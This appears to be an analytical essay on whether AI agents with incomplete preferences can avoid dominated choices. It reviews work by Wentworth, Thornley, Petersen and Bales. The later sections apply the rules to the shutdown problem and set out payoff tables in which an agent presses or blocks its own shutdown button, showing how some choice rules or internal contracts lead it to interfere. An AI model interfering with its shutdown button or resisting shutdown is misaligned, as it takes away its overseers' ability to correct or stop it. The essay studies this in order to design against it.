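Some AI safety researchers want artificial agents to have incomplete preferences. They are responding to an argument, set out in the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, that sufficiently advanced agents won't have such preferences. The argument is that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated sequence. A sufficiently advanced agent won't do that, so it will maximise expected utility. People who argue this way often add that such an agent is likely to seek power and resist being shut down. If an agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid dominated sequences, designers could aim for that kind of agent instead. Whether it can depends on how it chooses between options it can't rank.

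### A committee whose members can veto

In 2019 the alignment researcher John Wentworth modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can veto any change. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) recall his claim that nobody can exploit such a committee, although no single utility function describes it. His main example was a financial market, where traders each maximise their own utility and accept only trades that suit them.

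The committee gives up what it holds only for something every member prefers. If it can move freely around a finite menu, it therefore stops only at a maximal option. In the running example, with one member for each probability in the credal set, a committee that holds h keeps it, because neither f nor g is preferred to h by every member. E-admissibility corresponds to a different procedure, in which each member nominates a favourite and the committee may adopt only a nominated option. Under this procedure the committee cannot adopt h, because no member nominates it.

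The veto rule amounts to status-quo maintenance, so it is more specific than maximality, but it doesn't determine whether a committee that has nothing should choose f or g. Every member prefers both f and g to nothing, so the committee ends up with whichever is offered first.

An outsider can't work out how a committee's members rank the acts by offering it swaps. If one member ranks three acts f, h, g and the other ranks them g, h, f, every swap among the acts will be vetoed by one of them. The same is true if the rankings are f, g, h and h, g, f. But E-admissibility permits f and g for the first committee, and f and h for the second.

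### Contracts between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee. He and Lorell give an example in which two members, John and David, share a pizza. Both like cheese least and sausage most. John ranks the other toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, while David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. From time to time someone offers to replace their pizza with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one.

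Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the committee can't always get from mushroom to pepperoni. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, the committee could go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. But David might be worse off if pepperoni were offered often, since he would often lose anchovy. So Wentworth and Lorell randomize whether each veto lapses, with probabilities that leave the overall chance of ending with anchovy unchanged.

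The figures below come from a new calculation for a simple case. The members start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the four pizzas they don't have. Under the randomised contract, John always gives up his veto on anchovy, and David gives up his veto on pepperoni with probability 2/3.

| Final pizza | Chances in 64 with both vetoes | With neither veto | With the randomised contract |
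|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

The randomised contract shifts a probability of 3/64 from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. Each member assigns pepperoni one more unit of utility than mushroom, so each gains 3/64 in expected utility.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers B to A and can't rank C against either. They show that if no three options have this pattern, a single utility function describes the agent's preferences, provided the agent may refuse to swap options of equal utility. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or modify themselves until their preferences are complete.

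The menu of f, g and h does not have the pattern, because the agent prefers none of the acts to any other. The committee can still gain from a contract. Suppose it holds h and expects one offer of f and one of g. If members can veto trades, it keeps h, which is worth 0.4 to every member. If they instead agree to flip a fair coin and accept only f on heads and only g on tails, the contract is worth 0.5 to every member. It gives the committee the mixture that Walley's theorem requires, and it rules out h, as E-admissibility does, but the members don't have to settle whether f is better than g.

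The pattern does appear if we add f less 0.01 to the menu, since f is better than this act and g is unranked against both. A contract can then move some probability from the worse version of f to f. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that the members must agree about which offers are likely. The members of a credal set disagree about the probability of state 1, which doesn't matter if the offers are independent of the state. If f is offered more often in state 1, however, the members may not agree on the odds for the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between members might solve this, but they don't show how.

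They also concede that the committee members are short-sighted when they trade and far-sighted when they sign contracts. They think a designer or a training process might produce this combination. But a committee that chose a complete policy at the start wouldn't need a contract, because it could choose the policy that the contract describes. The contract argument therefore shows that a committee loses by using vetoes one offer at a time, not that an agent that plans ahead must rank all its options.

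### Thornley's policy

Thornley finds that none of the results cited as coherence theorems supports the argument that advanced agents will maximise expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not concern dominated choices. Dutch book arguments constrain probabilities, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete preferences. He answers the remaining argument, from money pumps, with a policy under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it previously turned down.

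In the simple money pump, the agent swaps f for g and then gets an offer of f less 0.01. It has already turned down f, which is better than f less 0.01, so under the policy it keeps g. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it can't rank g against f less 0.01.

Thornley argues that this is true in general for an agent that has transitive preferences, knows which trades are coming and reasons backwards from the last one. Suppose it passes up X and must then choose between Y and Z:

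1. An agent with foresight would have passed up X only if at least one of Y and Z was no worse than X.
2. Suppose the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X, which leaves only Z.
3. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity Z would be worse than X too.
4. Both Y and Z would then be worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

The proof extends easily to larger trees, as Thornley says, but only if the agent takes the policy itself into account when it looks ahead. Suppose it can take f plus 0.01, or pass and take g plus 0.01, or pass again and choose between f and g. If it passes twice, the policy forbids both f and g, because each is worse than something the agent has turned down. An agent that foresees this takes g plus 0.01 if it reaches the second step. Its preferences allow this, since g plus 0.01 is better than g and unranked against f.

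To apply the policy to the repeated menu of f, g and h, the agent also has to know what counts as an option. If options are single acts, the policy allows choosing h twice, because h is not worse than f or g. If options are whole series of acts, an agent that chooses h first has turned down "f, then g", which dominates taking h twice, so the policy forbids h in the second round. Thornley states the policy for trees whose branches end in final outcomes, which suggests the second reading.

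When a coin toss comes between two choices, the policy can go wrong whether the agent uses its preferences from before or after the toss. In the smaller version of Seidenfeld's tree, the agent passes up m at a price of 0.40, sees the coin land heads, and can then buy m for 0.35 or take 0.05. Before the toss, it preferred m at 0.40 to a sure 0.05. After heads, it can't rank them. If the agent uses its earlier preference, the policy forbids taking the 0.05. This is too strict, because taking 0.05 after heads and buying m after tails is the best plan when the probability of state 1 is 0.25. If the agent uses its present preference, the policy lets it take 0.05 after either result, and so end up with less than the 0.10 it turned down. To avoid both problems, the agent has to compare complete plans that cover both results of the toss.

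Elga would object that a past refusal shouldn't affect what an agent chooses now. His objection is about what rationality requires, whereas Thornley is asking what advanced artificial agents will be like. A designer can build such an agent to take its past refusals into account, whether or not rationality requires it.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops a rule for choosing among complete plans. He starts from Strong Maximality, which Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Strong Maximality removes every option that is worse than another, and then every option that the agent considers exactly as good as a removed one.

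The second step matters only for agents whose preferences are not fully transitive. If an agent is indifferent between X and Y, prefers Z to Y, and can't rank X against Z, maximality permits X from this menu, but Strong Maximality removes Y and then X. An agent with a credal set can't have these preferences, because whatever is better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other, so for that agent the two rules are the same.

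Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adds a memory. At each choice point, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the strongly maximal plans among those still open to it.
2. It drops any plan that was worse, at an earlier point, than another plan open to it then.
3. It may follow any plan that remains.

In the money pump, an agent that has swapped f for g can't then take f less 0.01, because it could have kept f, which was better. In the repeated menu, it may take h in the first round but not again in the second. Elga's agent may refuse A but must then accept B. The second step never makes the agent act against a preference, because it only selects among plans that the first step permits.

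Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proves that his rule makes an agent invulnerable under three accounts of how agents plan:

- An agent that makes a new plan at each point is invulnerable if the probability of a chance event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards.
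- An agent that reasons backwards from the last choice is invulnerable even without that condition.
- An agent that sticks to its first plan is invulnerable because it never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start.

He also proves that, for an agent that makes new plans, a plan it accepts now remains acceptable later, and it never accepts a continuation later that it would have rejected earlier. The rule therefore forbids the extra choices that let an agent using maximality depart from its plan. The proofs assume that the agent has exact probabilities and several utility functions. They cover the running example if p is the weight the agent gives to the first of two values, as with the hiring manager.

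### Whether E-admissibility would do better

Suppose the agent keeps Petersen's memory but uses E-admissibility instead of maximality. The result in the money pump is the same, because the two rules agree when there are only two options. In the repeated menu, the agent never takes h. Maximality lets the agent take h once, both with the memory and when it chooses among whole plans.

The memory protects the agent more than the choice between the two rules does. If a sure 0.6 replaces h, an agent that applies E-admissibility one step at a time can choose f and then g, which is a dominated sequence. The memory prevents this under either rule.

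E-admissibility may also require more information about the agent than a designer has. In the comments on Petersen's article, Petersen and Wentworth disagree about which members the committee needs. Suppose the agent prefers one trajectory (a complete course of events), u1, to another, u2, and can't rank either against a third, p. Petersen includes every complete ranking consistent with these preferences, which makes five, counting ties. Wentworth thinks two members are enough, since two can reproduce all the agent's preferences between pairs.

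Adding rankings consistent with the agent's preferences to the committee doesn't change which options are maximal, because maximality depends only on preferences between pairs. It can change which options are E-admissible, because an added ranking may put a new option first. If the committee includes every consistent ranking, the two rules agree, since, as Levi points out, each maximal option comes first in at least one of those rankings. E-admissibility can exclude a compromise such as h only if the designer has some reason, beyond the agent's choices between pairs, to leave some rankings out.

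### Whether the preferences become complete

An agent that must always consider the options it has turned down may have fewer and fewer choices left open. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. If an agent following his rule eventually acted as though its preferences were complete, their incompleteness would be of little use to a designer.

He argues that trammelling does not occur when the agent knows its decision tree. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but both destinations were permissible when it set off. The same is true of an agent that has adopted one of several permissible plans.

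But the agent may not know its whole tree. Suppose it takes g instead of f, believing this to be its last choice, and then gets an unexpected offer to swap g for f minus 0.01. Petersen's rule for such cases makes it keep g, although it can't rank the two. He proves that this effect is limited. If unexpected choices bring no new options, there is no trammelling. If they do, suppose all the options can be divided into groups such that the agent can compare any two options within a group but none in different groups. The agent's choice then always remains open among at least as many options as there are groups.

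The proof assumes that such a division is possible, but in the running example it isn't. Act f plus 0.6 is better than both f and g on every member of the credal set, so it would have to be in the same group as each of them, even though f and g are unranked. If a large enough bonus can close the gaps in an agent's preferences, the agent has no such groups and the bound doesn't apply. The bound does apply to an agent that never ranks options from different groups against each other, however large the bonus.

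Wentworth objects in the comments that Petersen has only moved the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because the agent picks a plan at time zero and then behaves as if it had the complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies that an agent offered three options (A, an improved version of A, and B) might pick B today and the improved A if it faced the same menu again, so its choice of B doesn't show that it prefers B.

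Petersen is right about what the agent prefers, but, as Wentworth points out, a designer also cares about what it does. Replacing maximality with E-admissibility would make Wentworth's worry more pressing. An E-admissible plan is best according to some member of the set, so an agent that carries it out behaves exactly as a maximiser of that member's expected utility could. Under maximality, the agent may take h and then f, a plan that is not best according to any member.

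### Leaving the shutdown button alone

These rules have a practical use in the shutdown problem, the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) formalises the problem in a theorem and uses it to argue for training agents to have incomplete preferences. In this proposal, the agent should have preferences between trajectories in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between trajectories in which it shuts down at different times. An agent with complete preferences would usually prefer some shutdown times to others, and so would have a reason to interfere with the button.

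Petersen's bound applies to this kind of agent, since no improvement makes a trajectory with one shutdown time better than one with another. But his rule is not enough to keep the agent from interfering. In a simplified version that Wentworth uses in the comments, there are two members, one that prefers the button to be pressed and one that prefers it not to be. Suppose that the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, and that leaving it alone lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, perhaps because the agent has to keep a channel open to its operators.

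| Act | Value to the member that wants it pressed | Value to the member that wants it unpressed |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button itself | 1 | 0 |
| Block the button | 0 | 1 |
| Leave the button alone | 0.4 | 0.4 |

These are the payoffs of f, g and h. E-admissibility forbids the agent to leave the button alone, even if the set contains every weighted average of the two members. Maximality permits it, but also permits the agent to press or block the button. If the members could sign a contract, they would toss a coin between pressing and blocking, which is worth 0.5 to each, and the agent would always interfere. Wentworth worries that the members would trade with each other in this way. Even if leaving the button alone involved no loss and were worth 0.5 to both members, E-admissibility would forbid it if these two were the only members. Here the designer wants the compromise that Levi wants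 to exclude, so E-admissibility makes the problem worse.

Petersen agrees that having several permissible options doesn't make an agent safe to shut down. Thornley's proposal adds a further principle, Timestep Near-Dominance, which according to Petersen requires, roughly, that the agent doesn't mind when probability shifts between trajectories with different shutdown times. Such an agent has no reason to give anything up to change the chance that someone presses the button, because it gains nothing from the change and is worse off whatever happens. The two members in the table don't represent an agent of this kind, because their values depend on that chance. However, this reasoning covers only cases where the agent must give something up to interfere. In the table, the agent gives up 0.1 by leaving the button alone, so an agent that was neutral about shutdown times could gain 0.1 by interfering.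 The proposal therefore also needs its other conditions on how the agent chooses.

Thornley's training method rewards agents for choosing at random between trajectories of different lengths. He takes such random choice to indicate a lack of preference, but it could also indicate indifference, and only the small-improvement test would tell the two apart. An agent that chooses at random at every step is also the most likely to end up with a dominated sequence, unless it remembers the options it has turned down.

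### Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation

These proposals assume that advanced agents will avoid dominated choices, and are meant to show that incomplete preferences needn't prevent this. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) questions the assumption. He considers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and asks whether developers and selection pressures will produce systems that nobody can lead into a guaranteed loss.

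Bales doubts that they will, partly because successful organisations are often exploitable. Company boards decide by majority vote, and majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. To exploit an AI system, someone would have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to offer the right trades. Such a person could also lie to the system or use economic power, and well-ordered preferences don't protect against that. Removing every possible money pump would take effort that developers could spend on improving the system in other ways. Calculating expected utilities exactly is also infeasible for an agent with a detailed model of the world. He expects development to push systems towards maximising expected utility, at least approximately, mostly in situations they are likely to meet.

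Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict how AI systems will behave, though he doesn't defend this at length. He reads Thornley as asking whether such systems will actually decide by maximising expected utility. The two views are compatible if an agent with incomplete preferences follows a plan that is best according to some member of its set, because a model with complete preferences would then fit all its behaviour.

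An agent that repeatedly chooses h loses payoff even if no one exploits it. A training process that rewarded total payoff could detect these losses and discourage the habit without making the agent rank f against g. Choosing h only once loses at most 0.1 in total, which is probably too little for such a process to detect.

Bales's point about costs also applies to the memory Petersen's proposal requires, because the agent has to keep track of plans that are no longer open to it. In the repeated menu, it needs to remember only whether it has already taken h. In a large decision tree with many different menus, it may have to compare its present options with a very long list of plans it has passed up.
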